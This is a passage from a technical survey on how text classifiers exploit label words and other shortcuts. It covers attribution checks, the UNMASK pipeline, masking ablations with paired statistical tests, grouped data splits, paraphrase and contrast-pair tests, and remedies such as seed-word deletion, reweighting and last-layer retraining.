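| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The gradient method was nearly perfect on BERT but found only about half of the ordered pair on the LSTM, where gradient times input did best. Averaging the gradient's numbers instead of taking their length cut the method's score on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4. Filippova and Ebert recommend taking the length when checking BERT classifiers.

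This recommendation is based on a single training run for each network and dataset, and on invented words that fully determined the label. A real label word may be harder to find, because it often indicates the wrong class and other words in the text usually indicate the same class as it does. Scores based on length are never negative, so they cannot show which class a word favours.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that some attribution methods systematically favour certain positions in a text or certain tokens, such as commas and full stops, and that this bias varies with the method, the model and the random seed. A comma may therefore rank highly even if the classifier barely relies on it.

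Agreement between methods is not a safe check either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared scores for features inside a language model, instead of words, with what happened when they removed or strengthened those features. Methods that agreed well with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) agreed poorly with the measured effects.

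Eshuijs and colleagues intervened on the model's internal activations from the start. An actor's name associated with bad reviews lowered GPT-2's accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 points, compared with a random name. They then ran the model on reviews with a random name, but copied in the activations of a few components from the run with the actor's name. Accuracy fell by 11.0 points, so those components accounted for more than half of the effect. Some were attention heads that responded to the name and shifted the output toward a label. The researchers built an attribution method that traces the output of such heads back to words.

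### From proposed patterns to tested ones

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK combines several of these ideas and tests whether the classifier uses what UNMASK finds. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI, an inference dataset similar to SNLI but with more varied text.

GPT-4o read 5,000 examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposed surface patterns that might predict a class. It wrote each pattern as a rule, a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no" or "not". This produced 625 candidate rules. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that each rule's code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. Removing duplicates and rules that still failed left 172.

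UNMASK then ran each rule on 70% of the examples and kept the rules that were associated with a class, after correcting for the number of tests, and whose association held in the other 30%. It measured strength by the odds ratio, which is the odds of the class when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. It ranked the surviving patterns by odds ratio, precision and coverage (the share of the class that has the pattern), and kept ten.

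The remaining steps tested the classifiers. UNMASK first checked whether a classifier chose the associated class too often when the pattern was present but the correct label was different. This was true for all ten patterns. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. UNMASK used the rule to check that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B had to arrive at the original label without being told it. UNMASK counted a pattern as one the classifier used if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated class by more than 3 points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

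It confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the results were the same in three training runs of each model. The table shows four of the patterns.

| Pattern | Class | Odds ratio | Coverage | Change for BERT, points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 88.5% | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 31.6% | −7.9 | Both |
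| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 1.0% | −7.4 | Neither |

The third pattern is the clearest case of a correlation that one model uses and another does not. RoBERTa learned from the same data as BERT, but its probabilities hardly changed when the pattern disappeared, which an analysis of the dataset alone could not have revealed.

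Ravuru and Srivastava draw a similar but shakier lesson from the last row, where the pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that UNMASK confirmed. The pattern failed because its test had only 27 edited examples, compared with 421 for negation. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test this small had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so BERT may well use this pattern.

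On two sets of film reviews, UNMASK found words such as "stupid" and "excellent" with average odds ratios of about 5, but confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct, since such words express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a review that lost "excellent" still had to praise the film in other ways. The null result shows that BERT could classify the reviews without these particular words, but BERT may still use them when they are present.

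A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edits preserved the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. However, when an example contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured change may overstate the effect of any one of them.

UNMASK can also find patterns that single-word scores miss. On the toxic comments in CivilComments, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. UNMASK's ten patterns included words for six of the eight identity groups annotated in the dataset, and both BERT and RoBERTa relied on them. One full run on the inference data cost less than $10 in language model fees.

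### What happens to label words in UNMASK

UNMASK's editing test should suit label words well. Deleting "INTJ" from a post does not change who wrote it, so nothing has to replace the word as evidence of the author's type. But a label word may not reach this test.

Before choosing the top ten patterns, UNMASK discards any that occur in more than 90% of a class, because they may be "definitional", or part of what makes a text belong to the class. That could be sensible for a question mark in a class of questions, but a printed label can be just as common. Nearly all the real articles in the ISOT corpus contain "Reuters", so UNMASK would discard the agency's name without testing whether the classifier uses it. It would keep a name found in half the articles. The filter is therefore most likely to remove label words when they are most useful to a classifier.

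The word-overlap pattern, which had the largest effect on BERT, nearly had the same outcome, with a coverage of 88.5%. Coverage alone cannot distinguish a definition from a leak, because both can appear in every member of a class. The availability test can tell them apart, but someone has to apply it.

Two other settings may cause UNMASK to miss label words. GPT-4o is asked for patterns that are not essential to the task, so it might reasonably leave out the name of a class. UNMASK also discards patterns whose precision is below 35%, a limit that suits three equally common classes. With 16 personality types, a word that raised the probability of a type from 6% to 30% would be a strong clue, but UNMASK would discard it.

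Ravuru and Srivastava describe the coverage and precision limits as optional. Anyone using UNMASK on data that may contain label words should run a keyword scan first and read the patterns that the 90% limit removes.

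## How do ablations and held-out phrasing show what a model has learned?

Once researchers have a list of words that may give the label away, they can run an ablation, in which they remove the words and measure how far the classifier's score falls. They can also test the classifier on held-out phrasing.

### The steps of an ablation

Suppose a classifier sorts Reddit posts by mental illness, and the label words are the names of the illnesses. An ablation then has six steps:

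1. List the names of all the classes, with their abbreviations, plurals and other forms.
2. Replace every listed word in every text with the same placeholder.
3. Run a keyword scan on the masked texts. It should do no better than the majority baseline.
4. Take a fresh copy of the original texts and mask the same number of randomly chosen words in each. This is the random-mask control.
5. Score a classifier that receives only the label words, for example as a count of each name.
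6. Compare the scores on the same documents with a paired statistical test.

The list in step 1 can be too short or too long. Murarka, Radhakrishnan and Ravichandran (2020), in *Detection and Classification of mental illnesses on social media using RoBERTa*, searched for roots such as "depress", which matches "depressed" and "depression" but also "antidepressants". For the library documents in SHELF, Bommarito listed each label, its plural and each of the label's words with five or more letters. A list that broad leaves fewer traces of the label, but it also removes legitimate evidence, so the drop in score is not due to leakage alone.

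Bommarito compared removing the label words from each document with removing the same number of random words. Removing the label words, an average of nine per document, lowered the average macro-F1 of 21 classifiers from 0.798 to 0.764, while removing random words lowered it only to 0.797. The order of the classifiers hardly changed when the label words were removed, with a correlation of 0.987 between the rankings before and after. Masking therefore does not always change which model looks best, although it did on some of the court decisions.

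The control matters more when the mask covers much of the text. *LEX-EC* (2026) masked words that served as evidence of personality in texts that language models classified. In its Facebook posts, masking removed about 40% of the words and left an average of 10 per post. Before masking, three links between GPT-4o's answers and the writers' recorded traits were statistically detectable, and afterwards none were. But a 10-word post may give a model too little information, whichever words are missing.

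Even a matched control has a weakness, because most randomly chosen words are common ones such as "the", and masking them has little effect on a classifier's predictions. A stricter control would mask words about as rare as the label words.

### Comparing scores on the same documents

When two classifiers are scored on the same documents, their scores can differ only because of documents that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. McNemar's test uses only those documents. Verma applied it to two linear models, a support vector machine and a passive-aggressive classifier, on 7,766 news articles. The passive-aggressive classifier changes its weights only when it misclassifies a training text or places it too close to the boundary.

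| | Support vector machine right | Support vector machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passive-aggressive right | 7,687 | 11 |
| Passive-aggressive wrong | 8 | 60 |

The passive-aggressive classifier made three fewer errors. If the two models were equally accurate, each of their 19 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 8 would occur 65% of the time, so the result is no evidence that either model is better.

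An ablation compares a model's answers on the original texts with its answers on the masked texts. If masking lowers accuracy by two points on 1,000 documents, it may have turned 25 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 3 times in 10,000. The same drop would result if masking turned 110 right answers wrong and 90 wrong answers right, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time. Only the first case is good evidence that masking had an effect.

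McNemar's test compares right and wrong answers, so it doesn't apply to AUC or macro-F1. For those, researchers can use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly samples the test documents at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between the two scores each time. *The Divergence Hypothesis* (2026) drew 2,000 such samples to compare masks on mental-health posts. In one comparison, macro-F1 changed by −0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to +0.023. A loss of 0.03 would also fit the data, so the result doesn't show that the mask had no effect.

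Both methods measure only uncertainty about the test documents. If the researcher trains a new network on the masked texts, part of the difference may come from the random starting values, so each version needs several training runs.

### Masking at test time and retraining on masked text

A researcher can mask the label's words in only the test texts to see how much an existing classifier depends on them. Masking them in the training texts as well and training a new classifier shows how well a classifier can do with the remaining text.

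The newsgroup posts from scikit-learn's documentation allow both comparisons. On posts without headers, signatures and quotations, a retrained classifier did no better than the original, so the original had apparently already learned the useful patterns in the remaining text. A much higher score for the retrained classifier would have meant that the original had missed some of those patterns.

A small drop in score after retraining without certain words may only mean that other clues can replace them, as they did for the name "Reuters" in the ISOT corpus. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) masked 64 class names and their plurals in both the training and test texts of a patent classifier, and the classifier's micro-F1 fell from 0.702 to 0.654. A classifier can therefore reach most of the original score without the names, but the original classifier may still have relied on them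 heavily.

Masking words only at test time may cause mistakes simply because the classifier has never seen the placeholder in those positions. Retraining on masked text lets the classifier get used to the placeholder, but it may also learn that the placeholder itself predicts a class.

### Deleting the word, replacing it or naming the wrong class

How words are edited can matter as much as which words are edited. Murarka and colleagues collected 17,159 posts from Reddit communities for five mental illnesses and from eight general communities, which formed a sixth class. They labeled each post according to its community. They trained RoBERTa on the original posts and edited only the test posts.

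| Edit to the test posts | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86 |
| About 10% of other words replaced with synonyms | 0.83 |
| Label word deleted | 0.75 |
| Label word replaced with "illness" | 0.68 |
| Label word replaced with another illness's name | 0.57 |

The synonyms are a rough control, because their number did not depend on how many label words a post contained. Replacing the label word with "illness" lowered performance more than deleting it. Murarka and colleagues had expected the opposite, since "illness" preserves some of the meaning. A real word used as a placeholder can itself affect the prediction, so testing several replacements is useful.

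Replacing the correct name with a wrong one tests whether a classifier follows the name even when it could classify the text without it. RoBERTa's F1 was 18 points lower with the wrong name than with no name, so the wrong names led it to predict the wrong class for many texts.

The score of 0.57 is still well above guessing among six classes, but it includes posts that weren't edited, namely those without their label word and all those from the general communities. It therefore doesn't show that RoBERTa often classified posts correctly despite the wrong name. The score on just the edited posts would be more informative.

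Murarka and colleagues edited only the name of a post's own class. This probably made deletion look more harmful than it was, because 31% of the posts from the bipolar community also mentioned depression. Deleting "bipolar" from such a post might leave "depressed" as the only illness named, so the deletion would work like a swap.

If researchers edit only each text's own label word and then retrain, they get the opposite problem, a score that is too high. Every class name left in a text is wrong for that text, so the new classifier can learn to rule that class out. Masking every class name in every text avoids both problems.

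### What remained after masking the personality types

In their personality study, Saeteros and colleagues combined targeted masking with a random-mask control. They trained a separate BERT on each version of the forum posts, so their results show how well a model can learn from the remaining text, not how the original BERT would handle masked text. The table gives the AUC for each letter pair. The last column gives the share of the original AUC above 0.5 that was lost when the type names and letters were masked.

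| Letter pair | Original | Types masked | Random words masked | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion/extraversion | 0.739 | 0.596 | 0.729 | 60% |
| Intuition/sensing | 0.735 | 0.565 | 0.751 | 72% |
| Thinking/feeling | 0.816 | 0.744 | 0.814 | 23% |
| Judging/perceiving | 0.743 | 0.600 | 0.731 | 59% |

Random masking changed the AUC by at most 0.016, and on intuition/sensing the score rose, which Saeteros and colleagues attribute to chance. The targeted mask also covered 1.6% of words but lowered the AUC by 0.072 to 0.170, so even the smallest drop was more than four times the largest change from random masking.

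Thinking/feeling performance fell the least when the type names were removed, because ordinary words could replace them. Saeteros and colleagues scored each word by how much more often one group used it than the other, adjusting for chance. For the "feeling" type, "INFP" scored 13.3, while "feel", a smiley and "love" scored 9.0 to 9.5. For introversion, "INFP" scored 5.1 and the highest-scoring ordinary word, "music", only 1.8. Without the names, BERT could still use emotional vocabulary to recognise the "feeling" type, but had little comparable evidence of introversion. Some of that vocabulary may come from descriptions of the type, so the AUC of 0.744 is not a clean measure of personality either.

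Masking also created a new clue and left some old ones in place. The placeholder became the strongest sign of extraversion, with a score of 9.3, compared with 4.0 for the Enneagram code "7w6". Extraverts' posts must have contained type names more often, and the placeholders preserved that difference. One masked example from an extravert consists largely of placeholders, in lists that look like entries in a forum game. Other personality jargon had not been masked, such as "ni" (introverted intuition), which scored 6.2 for judging, and "ti" (introverted thinking), which scored 4.2 for thinking.

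The remaining AUC of 0.596 for introversion/extraversion may therefore come partly from these traces. The random-mask control can't show whether placeholders predict the class, because it spreads them evenly over the classes. A simple check is to train a classifier only on the number of placeholders in each text. Deleting the names instead of masking them would avoid placeholders, but gaps in phrases such as "I am an" might still show where a name had been.

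BERT can't read a member's full set of posts at once, so Saeteros and colleagues cut the posts into fragments of 256 words, about five per person. They do not state whether they kept each person's fragments together when they set aside 10% of the data for testing. If some people had fragments in both the training and test data, BERT could have learned to recognise them by their hobbies or turns of phrase, which would have raised the scores on all three versions.

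### Splitting by author, source or template

A random split hardly ever separates people when each person contributes several texts. If there are V texts from each person and a share ρ of all texts goes into training, the share of test texts with at least one companion in training is

1 − (1 − ρ)^(V − 1)

If each person has five fragments and a random split puts 90% of the data in training, a test fragment has a 99.99% chance of sharing its person with at least one training fragment. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) gives the formula for this probability in benchmarks that store several versions of the same sentence. On a Bangla dataset with eight versions of each of 4,206 items, a random split gave a macro-F1 of 0.630. Keeping all versions of an item on the same side of the split lowered it to 0.598 and changed which system ranked first.

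A grouped split assigns whole groups of related texts to either training or testing. Texts should be grouped by author if the classifier has to handle new people, and by source if it has to handle new publications. Texts built from the same template belong in one group, as do paraphrases of the same text. *CHiPS* (2026), which identifies who wrote Romanian texts, assigns each source text to a split before cutting it into fragments, so no text has fragments in both training and testing. Synthetic data needs grouping too. In a pilot for SHELF, eight language models each wrote a document from each of 600 specifications, and a random split put documents from 598 specifications in both sets.

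Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, compared random and grouped splits on articles from the NELA news collection, where each article has its source's reliability rating. They balanced the classes, so guessing would be right half the time. For the grouped split, they kept each news site's articles together and averaged the results of five splits. The table shows accuracy.

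| Classifier | Random split | Unseen sites | Random split, shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title only | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, title only | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

All three classifiers lost at least 10 points on unseen sites. The last column shows how well a classifier can score just by recognising the site. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues shuffled the ratings among the sites, so each site's label had no relation to its reliability. RoBERTa still reached 95.0% with the full articles by learning which label went with which site.

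This proves that RoBERTa could have reached nearly all of its 96.9% accuracy in the same way, but not that it did. Its 80.4% on unseen sites suggests that it also learned something that carries over to them, although this may be style rather than reliability. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues found that RoBERTa did better on sites that resembled training sites with the same rating. Its accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90% across the five splits, so a single grouped split can be very misleading.

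Holding out whole groups of one kind may still leave another kind of overlap between training and test data. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) studied classifiers that assign commodity codes to the short descriptions in purchase records. When Gupta held out whole suppliers, 42% to 46% of the test descriptions still appeared in training, because different suppliers sell the same items. With a random split of California's records, 61% of test descriptions also appeared in training. Naive Bayes was right on 56.0% of the descriptions it had seen and 31.9% of the new ones, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

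In a commercial system built with these tests, outside Gupta's benchmark, human reviewers accepted 32.4% of the suggested codes for comparable items, close to the 31.9% for new descriptions. This supports the stricter estimate, though the match may be partly luck, since the companies using the system had their own categories and product descriptions.

### What else changes in a grouped split

Verma split the ISOT news corpus by subject, so the test articles covered subjects absent from training. The F1 score of the passive-aggressive classifier fell from 0.991 to 0.807, but the share of fake articles in the test data had also fallen, from 46% to 12%. When fake articles are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the articles a classifier flags, which lowers F1 even if the classifier separates the classes equally well. When Verma removed real articles from the test data until 46% were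 fake again, F1 rose to 0.943, so the change in class balance accounted for about three quarters of the apparent loss.

DistilBERT had scored 0.999 on the random split. On new subjects its F1 was 0.259, or 0.689 with the balance restored, because it labelled almost everything fake. Its AUC was 0.965, so it still ranked most fake articles above most real ones, but its threshold for calling an article fake was unsuitable. Training gave no sign of this problem because the validation articles Verma used to choose the final model came from the familiar subjects, and DistilBERT's F1 on them was above 0.999.

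A split by date lowered the scores much less than the split by subject. Publishers kept the same habits over the period, so later articles contained the same clues. Splitting the personality forum by author has the same problem. Held-out authors also write "INTJ", so a classifier that relies on type names could still score well. A grouped split exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working in the held-out groups.

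Verma also tested the classifiers on LIAR, a collection of short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. The AUC fell to 0.54–0.57. This suggests that the classifiers had learned very little about truth, but LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles about 415, so the change of format may explain part of the failure.

### Paraphrases that avoid the label words

Researchers can test whether a classifier works without a label word by rewriting the texts to leave it out. For example, "I'm definitely bipolar" might become a description of weeks of elation followed by weeks of despair. Unlike a masked text, a good paraphrase reads naturally and still contains evidence of the class.

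It is hard to remove a word from a text without losing its meaning. Bommarito told language models to write about a subject without using its topic words as labels. With one model, the share of documents that contained their topic's name fell from 82.2% to 4.4%. However, a judge that didn't know which instructions had produced each document found that coverage of the assigned topics had fallen by 11.7 percentage points. If a classifier fails on a text that no longer covers its topic, the failure doesn't show that the classifier relied on the topic's name.

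A check that a paraphrase has kept its meaning should not depend on the words that were removed. Bommarito avoided measuring the similarity between a document and its topic name, because removing the name lowers that similarity even if the document still covers the topic. A better check is to have people assign a class to each paraphrase without seeing the original, and to drop the paraphrases where their choice differs from the label.

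Paraphrases also have their own style, especially if one language model writes them all. This may be why the probes for malicious requests classified most paraphrases as harmless. Researchers can control for style by writing two paraphrases of each text, one that keeps the label word and one that avoids it. If the score falls on both, the new style or a change in meaning may be responsible. If it falls only on the version without the label word, the classifier probably relied on that word.

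Paraphrases also need a keyword scan, because rewriting can add label words. Bommarito tried a more discursive style, hoping to make documents harder to classify by their vocabulary. Instead, the share of documents that copied label terms exactly rose from 29.3% to 35.5%, and the macro-F1 of a TF-IDF classifier rose from 0.639 to 0.724.

### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two texts that contain the same label word but belong to different classes. One post might say "I have bipolar disorder" and describe the writer's mood swings. The other might say "My brother has bipolar disorder" and describe the writer's own flashbacks after a car crash, which would put it in the post-traumatic stress disorder class. A classifier that relies on the disorder's name will put both posts in the bipolar class.

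The fairest way to score such pairs is to count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. A classifier that always follows the name and one that guesses between the two classes both get half of the posts right, but the first gets none of the pairs right and the second gets a quarter.

Both posts in a pair must contain enough evidence for a careful reader to identify the class. A post that says only "my husband is an INTJ" does not reveal the writer's own type, so a wrong answer would prove little. The pairs also need variety, because if every misleading name follows "my brother" or "my husband", a classifier trained on similar examples can learn those phrases as a new shortcut. People write these pairs to be difficult, so the score does not estimate how often the classifier will fail in ordinary use.

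### How to read the results together

The table assumes that the mask is complete and that random masking changes the score very little, except where it states otherwise.

| Results | Most likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall with test-time masking, large fall after retraining | The classifier used the label words, and the remaining text is a poor substitute. | Look for traces in the remaining text before treating its score as a measure of the concept. |
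| Large fall with test-time masking, small fall after retraining | The classifier used the label words, but other evidence can replace them. | Test on unseen sources to see whether that evidence is another shortcut. |
| Small fall with test-time masking, small fall after retraining | The classifier can manage without the label words but may still follow them. | Swap in the names of other classes. |
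| Small fall with test-time masking, large fall after retraining | The new training run may have failed. | Repeat the training with different random starting values. |
| Random masking lowers the score as much as targeted masking | Damage to the text may explain the whole fall. | Mask fewer words or use paraphrases. |
| A wrong class name does more harm than a missing one | The classifier follows the name even when other evidence contradicts it. | Score only the texts that changed. |
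| Small fall with test-time masking, large fall on unseen sources | The classifier may rely on signs of the source, or the new sources may be harder. | Restore the class balance and repeat with other groups. |
| Large fall with test-time masking, small fall on unseen sources | The label words also occur in the new sources. | Use paraphrases without the label words. |
| Large fall on paraphrases with and without the label words | The paraphrases may have changed the class or introduced an unfamiliar style. | Have people label the paraphrases. |
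| Half of the texts in contrast pairs right, but almost no complete pairs | The classifier gives the answer that the shared word suggests. | Remove the word from both texts and test again. |

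## Does removing or reweighting label words repair the classifier?

When tests show that a classifier relies on label words, developers can delete the words, change how much each training text counts, or add edited texts. Each can weaken the link between a word and its class, but they often leave other clues to the label in place.

### Deleting the words

If a word never occurs in the training texts, a linear model on word counts has no weight for it, so the word doesn't affect its predictions on new texts. A pretrained network may still respond to a word like "INTJ" because the word appeared in the general text used for pretraining. Its developers should therefore delete the word from new texts too, or check that it has no effect.

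Deletion works only if the list covers every form of the marking. Zainab and colleagues also searched their sample of diplomatic cables for banners with spaces between the letters, such as "S E C R E T", which an ordinary search would miss, and found none. They looked at the 15 strongest TF-IDF features for each class and saw only general vocabulary. That check would catch a common marking but could miss a rare one. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, warns that substituting words from an incomplete list can introduce new spurious correlations. The placeholder can also become a clue to the label, as it did on the personality forum.

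If the list of label words to remove is too broad, it removes legitimate evidence. Deleting the letters "secret" wherever they occur would damage every mention of the Secretary of State, and deleting "confidentiality" would hide the subject of some sensitive cables.

Removing even a well-chosen list of label words may change a classifier's score little. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* identified 200 three-word phrases that revealed the outcomes of employment claims. A model trained on those phrases alone reached a macro-F1 of 56.07, close to the 62.27 of a model trained on the full text. But masking the phrases in the test texts lowered the full-text model's score only to 60.85. The model could predict almost as well from the remaining text, using either legal content or other traces of the outcome.

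In the ISOT news corpus, the classifier clearly replaced the deleted words with another shortcut, the publishers' style. Verma deleted the 100 words with the largest weights and retrained the classifier, which still had an F1 score of 0.960. With no words deleted, training on just 543 articles gave an F1 score of 0.933. Almost any sample of ordinary vocabulary reveals the publishers' style, so deleting a list of words cannot remove it.

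### When seed words assign the labels

Deletion has a clearer benefit in weak supervision, where developers have no labelled texts and use rules to assign the labels. For example, they might choose a few seed words for each class and label a text with the class whose seeds it contains. Many of these labels are wrong. In the 20 Newsgroups data, the seed "windows" put a post about a car's power windows in the computer class.

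A common way to filter out wrong labels is to train a classifier on all the labelled texts and keep only the labels it is most confident about. *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* (Dong, Wang and Shang, 2023) shows why this works badly when the labels come from seed words. Every training text labelled "computer" contains a computer seed word, so the classifier relearns the seed words and is also confident about a car post that was labelled "computer" because it contains one.

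Which texts were mislabelled mattered more than how many. Dong and colleagues made a second version of the data with the same error rates between the same classes, but chose the mislabelled texts at random. In that version, confidence was a good guide to which labels were right.

They therefore deleted the seeds from the texts used to train the classifier that selects the labels. They kept the half of the labels that this classifier was most confident about, trained BERT on them, and let BERT label more texts in five further rounds. The table shows the macro-F1 scores reported in *Seed word matching revisited* (2023), an earlier version of the paper.

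| Dataset | Wrong labels | No selection | Ordinary selection | Seeds deleted | Random words deleted | Only correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 16% | 83.9 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 5 classes | 13% | 80.1 | 80.0 | 86.1 | 84.8 | 90.6 |
| New York Times, 5 classes | 11% | 78.4 | 79.1 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 93.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 17 classes | 26% | 69.0 | 66.6 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 81.1 |
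| New York Times, 26 classes | 32% | 68.7 | 58.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 92.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 28% | 71.3 | 72.0 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 79.6 |

Selection without deletion was sometimes worse than no selection. Combining selection with deletion of the seed words raised the score by 2 to 21 points on five datasets and lowered it by 1.7 points on the film reviews. Perfect selection, shown in the last column, would still score 9 to 13 points higher on the New York Times articles.

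Deleting random words worked about as well, although it requires no knowledge of the seeds. A text usually contains only one or two seeds but many other words that indicate its class. If each word has a probability p of being deleted, the chance that every seed disappears and at least one useful word survives is

p^s × (1 − p^c)

where s is the number of seeds and c the number of other useful words. With one seed and 140 useful words, typical of the five-class newsgroup data, the best p is 96.5%. About ten words of a 286-word post survive, and the formula gives a 96% chance of success. Short film reviews have about 13 useful words, so the best p is 82% and the chance of success only 76%.

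Random deletion might also help by making the training texts more varied. To test this, Dong and colleagues deleted random words but always kept the seeds, and the classifier did much worse. When they removed all the seeds first, further random deletion helped only slightly. An important part of the benefit therefore came from removing the seeds.

The method did not significantly help X-Class, a system that assigns labels by comparing a language model's representations of texts and classes. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because X-Class's errors do not come from matching particular words.

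### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Reweighting leaves the texts unchanged but makes some count more than others in the training loss. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith used it to try to break the link between labels and thousands of words at once. They chose tasks about pairs of sentences, where no single word should reveal the answer.

They looked for a set of weights that would satisfy one condition for every word and label:

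total weight of texts with the word and the label / total weight of texts with the word = 1 / number of labels

An algorithm adjusted the weights to bring all these ratios as close to the target as possible. For SNLI, the inference dataset, it had to balance 3,866 words. One of them, "nobody", occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. To balance this word alone, each of the 13 exceptions would have to count about 364 times as much as each contradiction, so the model would learn about exceptions from very few sentences.

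The table shows how far, on average, the labels' shares were from their targets. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Serrano and colleagues also reweighted MNLI, but this widened its single-word gap, so they did not train models on it.

| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
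|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa and tested it on texts containing the words most strongly associated with each label. They compared its accuracy when the text had the word's usual label with its accuracy when the text had another label. If RoBERTa did not rely on these words, the two accuracies should be similar.

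On SNLI, the probability of getting such a large difference by chance was about 10⁻²³ or less before reweighting and about 10⁻¹⁴ after it. On QQP, that probability was still at most about 10⁻⁵ after reweighting. The evidence of bias disappeared only on QNLI, where it had already been weak. LSTMs trained without pretraining also remained biased on all three datasets, so pretraining cannot be the only cause.

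These probabilities measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the bias, so they do not show what share of the bias remained. Some of the difference may also arise because the exceptions are harder or badly labelled. In SNLI, for example, the sentences describe photographs, which seldom show whether something is a person's "favorite".

Word pairs may be another reason. Reweighting made single words less informative but pairs more informative, and a network can learn from pairs. Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing data may not be enough to remove bias from a model. Their evidence comes from one reweighting method and short English texts, and on SNLI the method reduced the single-word gap by only 30%.

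### Balancing groups and retraining the last layer

A more limited goal is to handle one known cue. Developers divide the texts into groups by class and by whether the cue is present, then train the classifier to do well on every group. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes the usual groups for MNLI, which has three classes and therefore six groups, depending on whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, has 16 overlapping groups because researchers track mentions of eight identities in each of two classes. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses a coarser version with four groups, based on whether a comment mentions any of the identities.

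In the earlier example with two features, the label word was right in 95% of texts and the concept in 80%, and the trained classifier always followed the label word. If the data are balanced so that all four combinations of label word and class count equally, the word is right only half the time, so its best weight is zero and the classifier follows the concept. Its accuracy then rises from 0% to 80% on texts with a misleading label word, but falls from 95% to 80% on the original data.

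Group DRO gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss. Just Train Twice does not need group labels for the training texts. It trains one model, gives more weight to the texts that model misclassifies, which are likely exceptions to the shortcut, and trains a second model on the reweighted texts.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a method that requires less computation. They train a network normally and discard its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. They then fit a logistic regression to those features, using held-out examples with equal numbers from each group, and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

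The table compares worst-group accuracy with average accuracy for BERT.

| Method | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6% | 78.6% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Last layer retrained | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |

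Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by about 9 points on MNLI and 14 on CivilComments, but lowered average accuracy by 0.7 and 4.9 points, respectively. Ravuru and Srivastava matched the 70.1% result on CivilComments using groups that UNMASK defined automatically.

The method works only if the network has learned the concept as well as the cue. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the backgrounds were mixed, but 94% on the same kinds of bird against plain grey. It had learned to recognise the birds, although the background often determined its answer. The network had been pretrained on other images, which probably helped.

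They had less success when a very simple cue was always right and the concept was much more complex, as with handwritten digits paired with pictures of vehicles. A text that contains its own label resembles this case when the concept is difficult. Reweighting may also be impossible because the data has no counterexamples. If every Polish decision headed WYROK is a judgment, there are no other decisions with that heading to give more weight.

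A linear model on word counts has only one layer, so retraining its last layer on balanced groups means training the whole model again on less data. Having several cues also creates too many groups to balance. Ten words that can each be present or absent produce 1,024 combinations in every class, most of which would contain few texts or none.

### Adding edited texts

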